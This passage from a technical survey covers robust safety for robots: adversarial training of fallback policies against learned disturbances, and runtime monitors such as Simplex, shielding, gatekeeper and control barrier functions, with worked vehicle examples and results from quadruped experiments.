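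The merger also gives up the modularity of the Simplex architecture. A joint policy must be retrained for each new task, which also changes its safety behaviour. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee of staying in the safe set. They also acknowledge that the large values of $K$ in the theory can make training numerically unstable, so they tune $K$ by hand to be as high as is practical.

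## Training a fallback policy against an adversary

A table of safety values is enough for the vehicle in front of the wall, but not for a walking robot. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has 36 state variables and takes 12 joint commands. All of these are continuous, so no computer can list every state, or even compare every possible action in a single state.

Training methods therefore replace each part of the safety recursion with a neural network. The safety critic estimates the value. The fallback network outputs the action that should attain the maximum, and the adversary network outputs the disturbance that should attain the minimum. All three start out inaccurate and have to improve together, which causes most of the difficulties described in this section.

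Foffano traces training a policy against an adversary to an early design with an actor, a disturber and a critic. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues extended this design with deep networks and called it robust adversarial reinforcement learning. They jointly trained a policy to stabilise a simulated robot and an adversary to destabilise it, but the score was still a total reward. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that the method ignored how each player's objective depends on what the other is learning.

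### One training loop, step by step

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, kept the two players and replaced the reward with the safety margin. Their critic $Q(s,u,w)$ takes a state, an action and a disturbance, and estimates the safety value of the state that these lead to. Training then repeats the following steps in a simulator:

1. The algorithm draws a starting state, and an opponent from a list of stored adversaries.
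2. At each time step the fallback outputs an action $u$, the opponent outputs a disturbance $w$, and the simulator computes the next state $s'$.
3. The algorithm stores the transition, together with the margin $g(s')$, in a memory called the replay buffer.
4. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a discounted target for each transition, as Q-learning does, $$y = (1-\gamma)\, g(s') + \gamma \min\big\{ g(s'),\ Q'(s',u',w') \big\},$$ where $u'$ and $w'$ are what the current networks would do in $s'$. $Q'$ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, so that the target does not jump with every update. The algorithm then adjusts the critic to bring $Q(s,u,w)$ closer to $y$.
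5. It adjusts the adversary so that its disturbances lower the critic's estimate.
6. After several rounds of steps 4 and 5, it adjusts the fallback once, so that its actions raise the estimate.

Suppose the vehicle is at distance 5 and speed 3 and brakes, and the adversary picks the weak brakes. The next state is distance 2 and speed 2, with a margin of 2. If the critic currently gives the state after that a value of −0.5, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $0.01 \cdot 2 + 0.99 \cdot (-0.5) \approx -0.48$. If the critic's estimate was 0.9, this update lowers it. Over many such updates, the estimate will approach the true value of −1 as the low value of hitting the wall propagates back to earlier states.

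The algorithm also uses the critic to train the two players. Because the critic is a smooth function of $u$ and $w$, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in either would change the critic's estimate, and it adjusts the weights of the players' networks accordingly. Both players receive a bonus for acting randomly, so that they keep trying new actions, and Hsu and colleagues reduce this bonus as training goes on.

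In the recursion, the adversary chooses after seeing the action. The adversary network in ISAACS receives only the state, so its advantage comes from the schedule in step 6, which updates the adversary several times while the fallback stays fixed and then trains the fallback against the adapted adversary. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows the recursion more closely by also feeding the action into the adversary network, which makes the adversary stronger and more targeted.

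The stored adversaries in step 1 are meant to keep the fallback from forgetting how to handle earlier adversaries, which can happen if it trains only against the latest one. Hsu and colleagues keep a leaderboard with one list of past fallbacks and one of past adversaries. From time to time they add the current pair, run several episodes for every new pairing, and record how often each adversary causes a failure. If a list is full, they drop its worst member. Adversaries that cause failures more often are then more likely to be used in training.

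### A race car with a known answer

A learned fallback is hard to judge without knowing how well the best possible one would do. Hsu and colleagues therefore chose a system small enough to solve on a grid, a simulated robot car half a metre long on a straight road with five obstacles. The car has five state variables: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. The disturbance acts on all five. The grid solution needs about 91 million numbers and 0.7 gigabytes, while the networks have fewer than 70,000 parameters and take up 284 kilobytes.

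They first trained a fallback without any disturbance, then trained an adversary against that fixed fallback, and finally trained the two together. They compared the result with two other learned fallbacks, one trained without disturbances and one trained with random disturbances. Both quickly became less safe as the test disturbances grew. The fallback trained against the strongest adversary lost the least safety and came close to the grid solution.

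Against the grid's worst-case disturbance, the learned fallback failed from 10.4% of the states from which the optimal fallback survives. This loss is tolerable in principle, because a monitor that accounts for it can keep the car out of those states, though this shrinks the recoverable set. Errors that make an unrecoverable state look safe matter more, and they come from the other two networks.

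### Two players that chase each other

Adversarial training can also fail to converge. For example, the fallback policy may learn to resist pushes from the left, so the adversary switches to pushing from the right. The fallback then adapts to those pushes but loses its resistance to pushes from the left, and the adversary switches back.

A model with one parameter per player shows how this happens. Let $\theta$ be the fallback's only parameter and $\psi$ the adversary's, and let the value be

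$$J(\theta,\psi) = \theta^2 + 2\theta\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2.$$

The fallback is trained to raise $J$ and the adversary to lower it. For any $\theta$, the adversary's best reply is $\psi = -2\theta$, which makes $J = -\theta^2$, so the fallback's best choice is $\theta = 0$. Suppose both players follow their gradients from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, with a step size of 0.1. Increasing $\theta$ would raise $J$ against the current adversary, so the fallback moves away from the solution, and the adversary moves away too. They spiral outward around the solution. After one turn, which takes about 50 updates, they are about 17 times as far from the solution as at the start.

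If the adversary takes steps four times as large, the same rule converges. One turn takes about 22 updates and ends at a quarter of the original distance. The adversary moves fast enough to stay near its best reply, so the fallback climbs $-\theta^2$, the worst case, instead of $\theta^2$. In this example, with very small steps, the rule converges if the adversary's steps are more than twice as large as the fallback's.

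The MAGICS algorithm builds on this result. Wang and colleagues treat training as a game with three players who commit in order: the critic first, then the fallback, then the adversary. The adversary learns faster than the fallback by a fixed ratio. The critic also takes the others' replies into account. In ISAACS, the critic reduces its error $L$ as if the two policies were fixed. But a change in the critic's weights $\omega$ changes what the policies learn, which changes the error again. MAGICS includes this indirect effect:

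$$\frac{dL}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega} + \frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\omega}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi},$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\psi^*$ are the weights with which the fallback and the adversary would respond to the critic. To find how these responses shift, the algorithm has to solve a linear system made of second derivatives. That made an update about 10.5 times as expensive as an ordinary one when they used soft actor-critic, the method on which ISAACS also relies. An approximation of the second derivatives brought the factor down to 1.8.

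They prove that training converges with probability one to a local equilibrium. At such a point no small change to the adversary lowers the value, and no small change to the fallback raises it once the adversary has replied. The proof has several conditions:

- Training starts close enough to the equilibrium.
- The adversary's learning rate exceeds the fallback's by more than some finite ratio, which depends on the problem.
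- The learning rates shrink over time at a suitable pace, and the critic's rate shrinks faster than those of the two policies.
- The gradients change smoothly, and the noise from sampling averages out to zero.

They also show that with a large enough ratio, non-equilibrium points where all gradients vanish become unstable, so a little noise is enough to push training away from them.

The first condition is the main weakness, because no one can check in advance whether a randomly initialised network is near an equilibrium, or whether that equilibrium is a good one. The equilibrium is also only local, so the adversary may have missed a very different and much worse attack. The theorem rules out endless circling near the solution, but it doesn't show that the resulting fallback policy is safe.

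The first experiment tested this on a pendulum, which a controller had to swing upright and hold there while an adversary pushed against it. With A2C, an older training algorithm that learns only from fresh runs, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against its own adversary. A baseline with equal learning rates won 59.6% against the same opponent. A third version kept the fast adversary but had an ordinary critic and won 36.4%, so the difference in speed did not help by itself here. The gaps were smaller with soft actor-critic.

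In the second task, a simulated two-legged runner, the Half Cheetah, had to run as fast as possible while the adversary twisted its feet. Against the MAGICS adversary, the MAGICS controller scored 972 with A2C, while the baseline scored 361. With soft actor-critic, the scores were 1,444 and 990. When the adversary tipped the cheetah over, the MAGICS controller had learned to turn the fall into a roll and get back on its feet, while the A2C baseline stayed on its back and wiggled.

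Both of these tasks used ordinary rewards. Wang and colleagues tested the safety version on a real Go2. They trained one fallback with MAGICS and one with ISAACS, each for 1.5 million steps in a simulator where the adversary could pull with up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. A person then tugged at the robot from different sides. The MAGICS fallback kept the robot standing for the whole 25 seconds, under a peak force above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS fallback, the robot fell at a lower peak force. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because a person's pulls vary between trials and Wang and colleagues give no failure rate over repeated trials.

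*Turning Safety into Competence* later applied MAGICS to a larger problem, a two-robot game in which the opposing robot was the adversary. The fallback and critic had hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and training ran 2,048 simulated games in parallel on a workstation with a consumer graphics card. Training at this scale is now feasible on modest hardware, but robots using the resulting safety filter still broke a safety rule in 10% of their simulated games.

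### Random models and learned ensembles

An adversary is expensive, since it adds a network, has to learn faster than the fallback and can make training unstable. The most common cheaper method is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws the model at random from the family and an ordinary algorithm trains one policy on the mixture. The two methods optimise different things. If $J(\pi, m)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under model $m$, domain randomisation looks for

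$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m}\, J(\pi,m), \qquad \text{and adversarial training for} \qquad \max_\pi\ \min_{m}\ J(\pi,m).$$

Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving or by braking, and the road is wet 5% of the time. Swerving leaves a margin of 3 metres on a dry road and −1 metre (a crash) on a wet one. Braking leaves 1 metre on a dry road and half a metre on a wet one. The average margin is 2.8 metres for swerving and just under 1 metre for braking, so a car trained with domain randomisation will learn to swerve. If the car is trained against an adversary, the adversary always makes the road wet, so the car learns to brake.

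Domain randomisation can find the right fallback policy but give it the wrong value. In the wall example, it learns to brake because braking is the best action on any road. But at distance 5 and speed 3, the vehicle stops with 1 unit to spare on a dry road and ends up 1 unit beyond the wall on a wet one. If the road is wet 5% of the time, the average value is 0.9, and a monitor that relies on this average will let the task policy continue. Success rates also hide this problem. A fallback that always fails under one of a hundred equally likely models can still succeed in 99% of test runs.

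Random sampling is even weaker when the disturbance can change at every step, because random pushes tend to cancel out. In one of the race-car tests, the disturbance could shift the car sideways at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the car did not correct for it, a steady push at that speed would move it from the middle of the road to the edge in 5 seconds. If the simulator instead draws a new random push every tenth of a second, the car typically drifts about 4 centimetres in the same time. Training could run for a very long time without producing a steady push. This fits the steep decline that Hsu and colleagues found in their fallback trained with random disturbances.

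Domain randomisation remains useful where the average is what counts. It suits a task policy, for example, whose mistakes a fallback can correct.

The other method that needs little computation is the learned ensemble. In Foffano's version, the adversary sees the action before picking one of the three models, and the policy maximises its expected total reward under the worst sequence of picks. To train a fallback, a designer would have to replace that reward with the worst margin.

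Foffano also built a version in which the adversary picks a model at random with probability $\epsilon$ and the worst one otherwise. A designer can set $\epsilon$ anywhere from 0, which is fully adversarial, to 1, which is domain randomisation over the ensemble.

Picking the worst model matters because a policy trained on a single learned model tends to exploit the model's errors. For instance, a robot might learn to rely on recovering from a fall that no real robot could recover from. If one of the three models correctly predicts that the recovery would fail, the adversary will pick that model, and the policy will no longer benefit from the error.

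### When the adversary is too weak

A high success rate against the training adversary can mean that the fallback is good or that the adversary is bad, and the score does not distinguish the two. The pendulum tournament of Wang and colleagues shows how far apart they can be. The table gives the share of games that each controller won, all of them trained with soft actor-critic:

| Controller | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the adversary with higher speed only | Against the adversary with equal speed |
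|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Higher adversary speed only | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Equal speeds | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The adversary that learned at the same speed as its controller lost about four in five games against every controller. A designer who had trained only that pair would have reported a success rate of 80% for the controller, but a better adversary cuts it to about 60%. MAGICS did not always produce the strongest adversary. Its controller did slightly worse against the adversary in the middle column than against its own, and in the A2C version of the tournament the baseline controller did worst against the baseline adversary. An adversary may be good mainly at beating the controller it trained with.

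The race car example allows a comparison with the true worst case. In 12% of the states where the learned fallback fails against that worst case, a simulation with the learned adversary wrongly predicted survival. The faster updates and the leaderboard had reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

Oh and colleagues add a second stage of training. They collect fallbacks from different points of several training runs with different random seeds, then train a new adversary against all of them so that it learns to respond well to many kinds of behaviour. This is needed because their safety filter can choose actions that the original fallback would never take, and an adversary trained only against that fallback might respond badly to them. The guarantee for the new adversary is again local, since it covers only disturbance policies whose network weights are close to those of the trained adversary.

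Another solution is to use the learned adversary only during training. Hsu and colleagues train the fallback against it, then check the fallback's plan against every disturbance within the bound while the car is running. A weak adversary still produces a worse fallback, which makes the filter more cautious, but it can't make a dangerous plan pass the check.

### When no policy could win

An adversary can also be too strong for any fallback. In the pendulum that Oh and colleagues use, the angle $\alpha$ from the upright position changes according to

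$$\ddot{\alpha} = 10 \sin\alpha + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{F}{2}\cos\alpha,$$

where the motor command $u$ lies between −20 and 20 and the adversary's force $F$ between −2 and 2. In the upright position the motor can contribute 10 and the adversary only 1, so the controller has plenty of authority. If the limit on $F$ were above 20, the adversary could overpower the motor even there. It would only have to push the pendulum towards the side on which it was already falling, and no state would be safe.

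Training continues without an error even when the adversary is unbeatable. The safety value still differs between a narrow failure and a bad one, so the fallback learns to fail by as little as possible. That behavior may be quite different from what it should do against disturbances it could survive. On a system with dozens of state variables, the training curves also look much the same whether the adversary is unbeatable or the fallback has not learned enough.

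The basic protection is the limit on the adversary, and how well it works depends on the designer's choice. ISAACS also helps somewhat by first training the fallback without disturbances, so that it has some competence before it faces the adversary. Hsu and colleagues also trained fallbacks under several limits to compare their robustness, and designers can use the same procedure to find the limit at which safety collapses. If that limit is below the disturbances the system will actually meet, more training will not help, and the designer needs stronger motors or milder operating conditions.

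Designers can limit the training adversary to less force than the system might meet in use. The Go2 that withstood a peak of more than 120 newtons had trained with at most 50. The adversary could choose the worst direction at every moment, which a person tugging on a rope cannot do. This gives no guarantee above 50 newtons, but it suggests that training against a moderate worst case can prepare a robot for stronger, less well-aimed forces.

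### Errors at the edge of the safe set

Every learned critic has some error. Overestimating the value by 0.05 is harmless in a state whose true value is 2, but if the true value is −0.03, it makes an unsafe state look safe. States with values near zero lie along the edge of the safe set, where a filter that intervenes as late as possible hands control to the fallback policy.

Hsu and colleagues compared their critic with the grid solution and found that 1.4% of its classifications were false reports of safety and 20.4% were false alarms. Most of its errors were therefore on the cautious side, but even a small rate of false safety matters when the task policy keeps driving towards the edge. They tested this from 395 starting states in which the task policy alone would have crashed and the learned fallback could have saved the car. A filter that used only the sign of the critic's estimate kept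 the car safe in 94% of the runs.

The simplest remedy is to intervene earlier. When the fallback took over at any estimated value below 0.05 instead of below 0, the car stayed safe in every run, but the fallback intervened more often. The 0.05 threshold came from hand-tuning in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. On a real robot, a designer would have to choose the threshold before the first run, without knowing how large the critic's errors are.

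This problem is much worse on a larger system. In work from 2026, Oh and colleagues trained a fallback for a simulated Go2 robot and let an adversary push it anywhere on its body with up to 50 newtons. The robot failed if any corner of its torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The task policy alone kept it safe in 16% of 50 trials. Adding a filter that switched to the fallback at the last moment raised this only to 38%. They attributed the poor result to errors in the networks, which matter more when the filter intervenes late because the fallback then has no room for a mistake. The robot also switched between the two policies so often that it hardly moved forward.

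In the same test, a filter that used the learned value to correct the task policy's actions gradually, well before the robot reached the edge of the safe set, kept it safe in all 50 trials. This filter's networks came from the same kind of adversarial training, with an extra stage of adversary training. That extra stage and the rule for using the networks accounted for much of the difference.

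## Deciding when the fallback takes over

A monitor has to decide at every step whether the task policy may act. If it waits too long to intervene, the fallback can no longer keep the system safe, and if it intervenes too early, the task never gets done. Engineers have proposed many rules for this decision, and nearly all of them rest on the same argument by induction.

### The inductive argument

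Let $R$ be the fallback's recoverable set for the whole model family. From every state in $R$, and under every model, the fallback reaches the home set within $N$ steps without leaving the allowed set. At each step the monitor predicts where the task policy's action would take the system and applies the rule

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } f_m(s, u_{\text{task}}) \in R \text{ for every model } m, \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

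Suppose the current state is in $R$. If the task policy's action passes the monitor's check, the next state is also in $R$, because that is what the monitor checks. If the action fails, the fallback acts, and the system follows a path that the monitor checked one step earlier. The rest of that path still leads home, so the next state is again in $R$. The system therefore never leaves $R$, and since $R$ lies inside the allowed set, it never breaks a safety rule, however bad the task policy is.

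The argument assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state, since no earlier check covers the first step. It also assumes that the real system behaves like some model in the family, and that each check finishes before the next action is due. A late check does no harm if the monitor treats it as failed and uses the fallback. The monitor also has to know the current state. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) suggest accounting for moderate sensing errors by enlarging the failure set and the bound on disturbances.

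For the vehicle in front of the wall, one more step of coasting at speed 3 uses up 3 units of distance. If $a$ may be 1, the vehicle then needs 6 more units to stop, so the monitor allows coasting only from $d = 9$ upwards. A monitor that assumed $a = 2$ would already allow it from $d = 7$. The table follows a vehicle on a wet road whose task policy always wants to coast:

| Distance and speed | After one more step of coasting | Room needed from there | Decision |
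|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 3 | 8 and 3 | 6 | coast |
| 8 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 6 | brake |
| 5 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 | coast |
| 3 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | brake |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | brake |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | parked |

The vehicle stops exactly at the wall. With the assumption $a = 2$, the monitor would have let the vehicle coast in the second row to distance 5 at speed 3, from which weak brakes can no longer stop it in time. The induction would still be valid, but its assumption about the brakes would be false.

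### Black-box Simplex

The original Simplex architecture required engineers to verify the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by storing a checked plan at every step. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) Their design is the inductive argument in its plainest form:

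1. The task policy proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of its own commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. A decision module checks whether the whole sequence is permanently safe. The system has to stay in the allowed set while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever, whatever the disturbances.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old sequence.
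5. The module sends the first stored command to the system and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

At distance 11, the vehicle's module accepts "coast, brake, brake, brake". It carries out the first command and stores the other three. At distance 8, the same proposal fails the module's check, so the module uses the first stored brake command. If the fallback were a badly trained network that proposed coasting into the wall, that proposal would also fail the check and the vehicle would still brake.

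Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that the module is correct and starts with a permanently safe sequence. A module that rejected every proposal would also meet this condition, so they also prove that the task policy keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe sequence available, the fallback finds such a sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. The fallback needs to be trained well to meet the second of these three conditions.

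They tested the design in a simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, and anything below 500 feet counts as a near collision. Adding a decision module that required 1,500 feet of separation kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With the module, fifteen aircraft, which had 240 state variables in total, stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The module could also let aircraft fly more directly. In a case with four aircraft, the networks alone sent them on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while with the module they came within 1,600 feet of each other.

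These simulations show that the logic works when the module's model is right. To allow for errors in the model, Mehmood and colleagues calculated every state that seven ground robots could reach under bounded disturbances, instead of running a single simulation. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. A stored list of commands cannot react to what happens, so if a robot's speed is slightly uncertain, the region it might occupy keeps growing, and the check has to confirm that all of that region is clear. A fallback that observes the state and corrects its course keeps the region smaller and can recover from more states.

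### A threshold on the learned value

The rule that requires the least computation uses no simulation. Given the current state $s$ and the task policy's proposed action $u$, the adversary network outputs the worst disturbance $w$ it can find, and the critic estimates the safety value $Q(s,u,w)$. If the estimate is at or above a threshold, the system takes the proposed action; otherwise the fallback acts.

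Oh and colleagues call this the least-restrictive filter. With exact values and a threshold of zero, it permits every action after which the best possible fallback could still recover. For example, the vehicle may coast at distance 9 and speed 3, because coasting leads to a state whose safety value is exactly 0, but it may not coast at distance 8 at the same speed.

When the rule uses learned values, however, no checked recovery plan is available. The critic estimates that some recovery exists, but nothing confirms that the fallback network can carry it out. The rules that simulate the fallback's path take more computing time but do not depend on the critic.

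### Model predictive shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) checks each action by using a model of the dynamics to simulate one step of the task policy from the current state, followed by up to $N$ steps of the fallback. If the simulated system reaches the home set without leaving the allowed set, the task policy acts; otherwise, the fallback acts. Computing time grows in proportion to $N$, and Bastani notes that treating a time-out as a failed check preserves safety.

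Bastani builds the fallback from two controllers. A simple controller holds the robot at a point of rest, such as standing upright, and a recovery policy brings the robot there. Without the recovery policy, the recoverable set would consist only of points of rest, and the robot would never move. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning. Each training run starts from a state that the task policy reaches after a random number of steps, so the recovery policy is trained in the situations where the robot will need it.

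Some points of rest are unstable, like a pole balanced upright, which the slightest push topples. For these points, Bastani uses a linear feedback controller that corrects small deviations. Bastani then computes a region around the point in which the controller provably keeps the system safe, and uses that region as the home set.

The method assumes that the dynamics are known and contain no randomness, so one simulation is enough. If the brakes could have either of two strengths, the monitor could run one simulation for each. If disturbances can change at every step, no finite number of simulations covers every case.

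### Tubes around the predicted path

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances with a known distribution. Its fallback plans a reference path to a point of rest instead of using a learned policy, and recomputes its actions at every step to stay close to that path. The monitor simulates the fallback many times with random disturbances and, for each future step, fits a box around the deviations from the reference path. The boxes form a tube, and the task policy may act if the whole tube lies in the allowed set and its end lies in the home set.

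The number of simulations determines how far the monitor can trust the tube. For a system with $n$ state variables, a box that contains all of $M$ samples captures a new sample with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left( n \ln\frac{2eM}{n} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta} \right),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the samples themselves were misleading. With four state variables and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, the formula requires about 600,000 simulations, and the error probabilities of all the future steps add up. Li and Bastani found this too slow to do at every step. In their experiments they used 1,500 simulations, computed the boxes once from a fixed starting state and reused them everywhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee.

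Shielding with tubes prevented every failure in three simulated tasks, one with a pole on a cart and two with a particle moving among obstacles. Each task was tested on 50 scenarios with three random seeds. Shielding without tubes was only slightly safer than the unprotected task policy. In the hardest task, the tubes reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

Even the full theorem guarantees only that, at each step, the next state is again recoverable with high probability. If that probability were 99.9% per step, the chance of staying recoverable for 1,000 steps would be 37%. No stronger guarantee is possible when a disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

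Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a bounded disturbance and computing a region that contains every path the disturbance could cause. Their monitor lets the task policy act only if this whole region is safe, and otherwise continues with the last fallback plan that passed. According to the *ISAACS poster*, this check kept the simulated race car safe in every run. But the computed region also contains paths that no disturbance could produce, so the monitor rejects many harmless actions. Nguyen and colleagues note that the monitor intervened five times as often as a filter based on the exact grid solution.

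### Gameplay filters

Nguyen and colleagues simulate a single path instead of using the tube. They train the fallback against an adversary in simulation, using the reach-avoid form of the safety value, so that the fallback also learns to reach a home set such as a stable stance. While the robot operates, a simulator tests the action that the task policy proposes. The simulated robot takes the action, and the fallback then tries to reach the home set while the adversary tries to make it fail. If the fallback loses, the filter blocks the action.

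One game is enough in theory because a fallback that survives the worst opponent survives every other. Running only one game also makes the method fast enough for large systems. Engineers can compute a filter on a grid for systems with up to five or six state variables, but a drone needs 12 and a legged robot between 30 and 50. Earlier filters for legged robots used simplified models that are accurate only near a normal gait, so they stopped working when a push or an unexpected obstacle forced the robot out of that range. The gameplay filter simulates all 36 of its robot's state variables with an ordinary physics engine and the manufacturer's model of the robot.

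The robot experiments used two four-legged robots with different bodies and sensors. Neither fallback was trained further on the real robot. Nguyen and colleagues report that their filter protected the robots better under strong tugging and on terrain that was not in the simulator, without intervening as often as tube-based filters do. They call this the first demonstration of a filter with a full model on legged robots.

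The main weakness of a gameplay filter is its learned adversary. If the adversary fails to find the worst disturbance, the fallback could win the simulated game and still fail in reality. The *ISAACS poster* states that on the race car, filters of this kind "can fail, but rarely do". Unlike a threshold on the critic, a gameplay filter at least confirms that the fallback can complete its manoeuvre against one demanding adversary.

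### The gatekeeper algorithm

Shielding checks whether the fallback could take over after one more step, but that can be the wrong moment to check. Suppose a car's fallback is to pull over onto the hard shoulder, and a barrier ahead blocks the shoulder for a stretch that takes four seconds to drive past. As the car reaches the barrier, the monitor detects that pulling over will be impossible after one more step, so it makes the car pull over immediately. It does this again whenever the task policy sets off, so the car never gets past the barrier, even if the road ahead is empty.

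The gatekeeper algorithm of Agrawal, Chen and Panagou also checks later times for switching to the fallback. Its monitor takes the same inputs as shielding, plus a search horizon $T_H$. It simulates the task policy for a time $T_S$ and then the fallback, starting with $T_S = T_H$ and trying shorter times until the path is safe and ends in the home set. It outputs the longest safe $T_S$. If this time is positive, the task policy acts while the monitor counts down to the next search, and if it is zero, the fallback acts. With a search horizon of six seconds, the car in the example can drive past the barrier because pulling over afterwards is safe, but with two seconds it gets stuck, as it does under shielding.

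While the car is beside the barrier, though, it has no fallback it can use immediately. Its safety depends on the task policy driving as the simulation predicted, so the monitor must be able to predict both the task policy and the fallback. If another car brakes unexpectedly, a plan to pull over in three seconds is of little use. Shielding relies far less on predicting the task policy, because it lets that policy act for only one step before the fallback can take over.

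In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) derive bounds on how much a path produced by the algorithm can fall short of the best possible one. They also study how this loss depends on the choice of fallback and home set.

### Returning control, and chattering

The inductive argument also applies to returning control to the task policy. While the fallback is in control, the monitor keeps checking the task policy's proposals, and the task policy can act as soon as one passes. Bastani points out that a running robot slowed by the fallback does not have to stop first. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 12 ground robots that had to cross a circle while staying more than 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected the task policy's command 10 times and returned control after each intervention. All the robots reached their targets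 and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

When the fallback in Li and Bastani's method is already following a plan, a new plan made from the next state may fail the check even though the current plan is still good. Their monitor therefore keeps the current plan as long as it passes the check.

Returning control as early as possible can cause chattering, or rapid switching between the two policies. The fallback moves the system slightly away from the edge of the recoverable set, the check passes, and the task policy pushes the system straight back. The vehicle on the wet road chatters when it brakes, coasts and brakes again. On a legged robot, each switch also abruptly changes the joint commands. The simulated quadruped of Oh and colleagues hardly moved forward under a threshold rule for this reason.

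A simple remedy is to use two thresholds. The fallback might take over when the safety value falls below 0 and return control only once it exceeds 2. This reduces the number of switches but makes each intervention longer.

### Backup control barrier functions

The other remedy is to adjust the task policy's action gradually. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this approach with Simplex designs, which switch between controllers. It uses a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive on the set of states that the system should stay in, and requires

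$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all.

The difficulty is finding a function $h$ for which the system always has an action strong enough to meet this condition. Distance to the wall would not work, since a fast vehicle close to the wall cannot stop the distance from shrinking. Backup control barrier functions, as Kim and colleagues describe them, use the fallback to construct $h$. The monitor simulates the fallback from the current state and sets $h$ to the smallest margin along its path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the home set. The inputs are the state, the proposed action, the fallback and a model. The monitor then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition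 at several points along the path. It outputs this adjusted action, and the fallback itself never takes control.

Suppose the road is certainly wet, the vehicle can brake at any strength from 0 to 1, and a stepwise version of the filter lets the safety value fall by at most half in each step. At distance 9 and speed 3, the value is 3, so it must be at least 1.5 after the next step. Coasting would reduce it to 0. Braking at half strength takes the vehicle to distance 6 and speed 2.5, from which it needs 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 units to stop, so the value is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. In the next two steps, the filter brakes at strengths of 0.625 and 0.75. Shielding would instead have let the vehicle coast at distance 9 and then made it brake at full strength.

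### Barrier functions from adversarial training

A backup barrier function needs the equations of motion at run time, in a form that is rarely available for a robot whose feet strike the ground. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues showed that the robust safety value can serve as the barrier function instead. Their filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

$$\min_{w} Q(s,u,w) \ge \beta\big(V(s)\big),$$

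where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0) = 0$ and $\beta(r) \le r$. In the vehicle example, $\beta(r)$ was $r/2$. The condition involves only the two value functions, so the filter needs neither equations nor a simulator once training is complete.

They prove that, starting from a safe state, the filter always allows at least one action. In a safe state, the best fallback action keeps the worst-case value at $V(s)$, which is at least $\beta(V(s))$, so that action passes. After any action that passes, the next state is also safe. With exact values, this holds everywhere in the safe set, so the gradual adjustment does not require a smaller set than the threshold rule.

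The practical version uses neural networks for $Q$ and $V$ and a trained adversary's output in place of the minimum over disturbances, so its guarantee is only local. On a pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright, the learned filter recovered nearly all of the safe set found by a grid computation, far more than a hand-designed barrier function did. All twenty runs that started near the edge stayed safe, each against a numerically computed worst-case disturbance. This filter kept the simulated quadruped safe in every trial. It also changed the task policy's commands much less than the threshold rule did, and the robot kept walking.

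Two papers from September 2026 tested related filters on real robots. In *LEAP-CBF*, a Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it at random. In training, the drone was assumed to fly straight at constant speed. *LEAP-CBF* reports that its filter did best on both safety and progress towards the last waypoint, ahead of a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

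In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, an adversary also pushed its torso with up to 30 newtons. A filter trained on the reach-avoid value often got the robot across, but it could fall on landing or soon after. Under the reach-avoid value, reaching the target set is enough for success, but this is safe only if the robot can stay there afterwards. The new filter also requires the robot to remain safe after it arrives, and had a significantly higher success rate than both baselines.

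### A comparison of three rules

Kim and colleagues gave the same fallback to three filters: backup barrier functions, model predictive shielding and the gatekeeper algorithm. They compared the sets of states in which each filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions.

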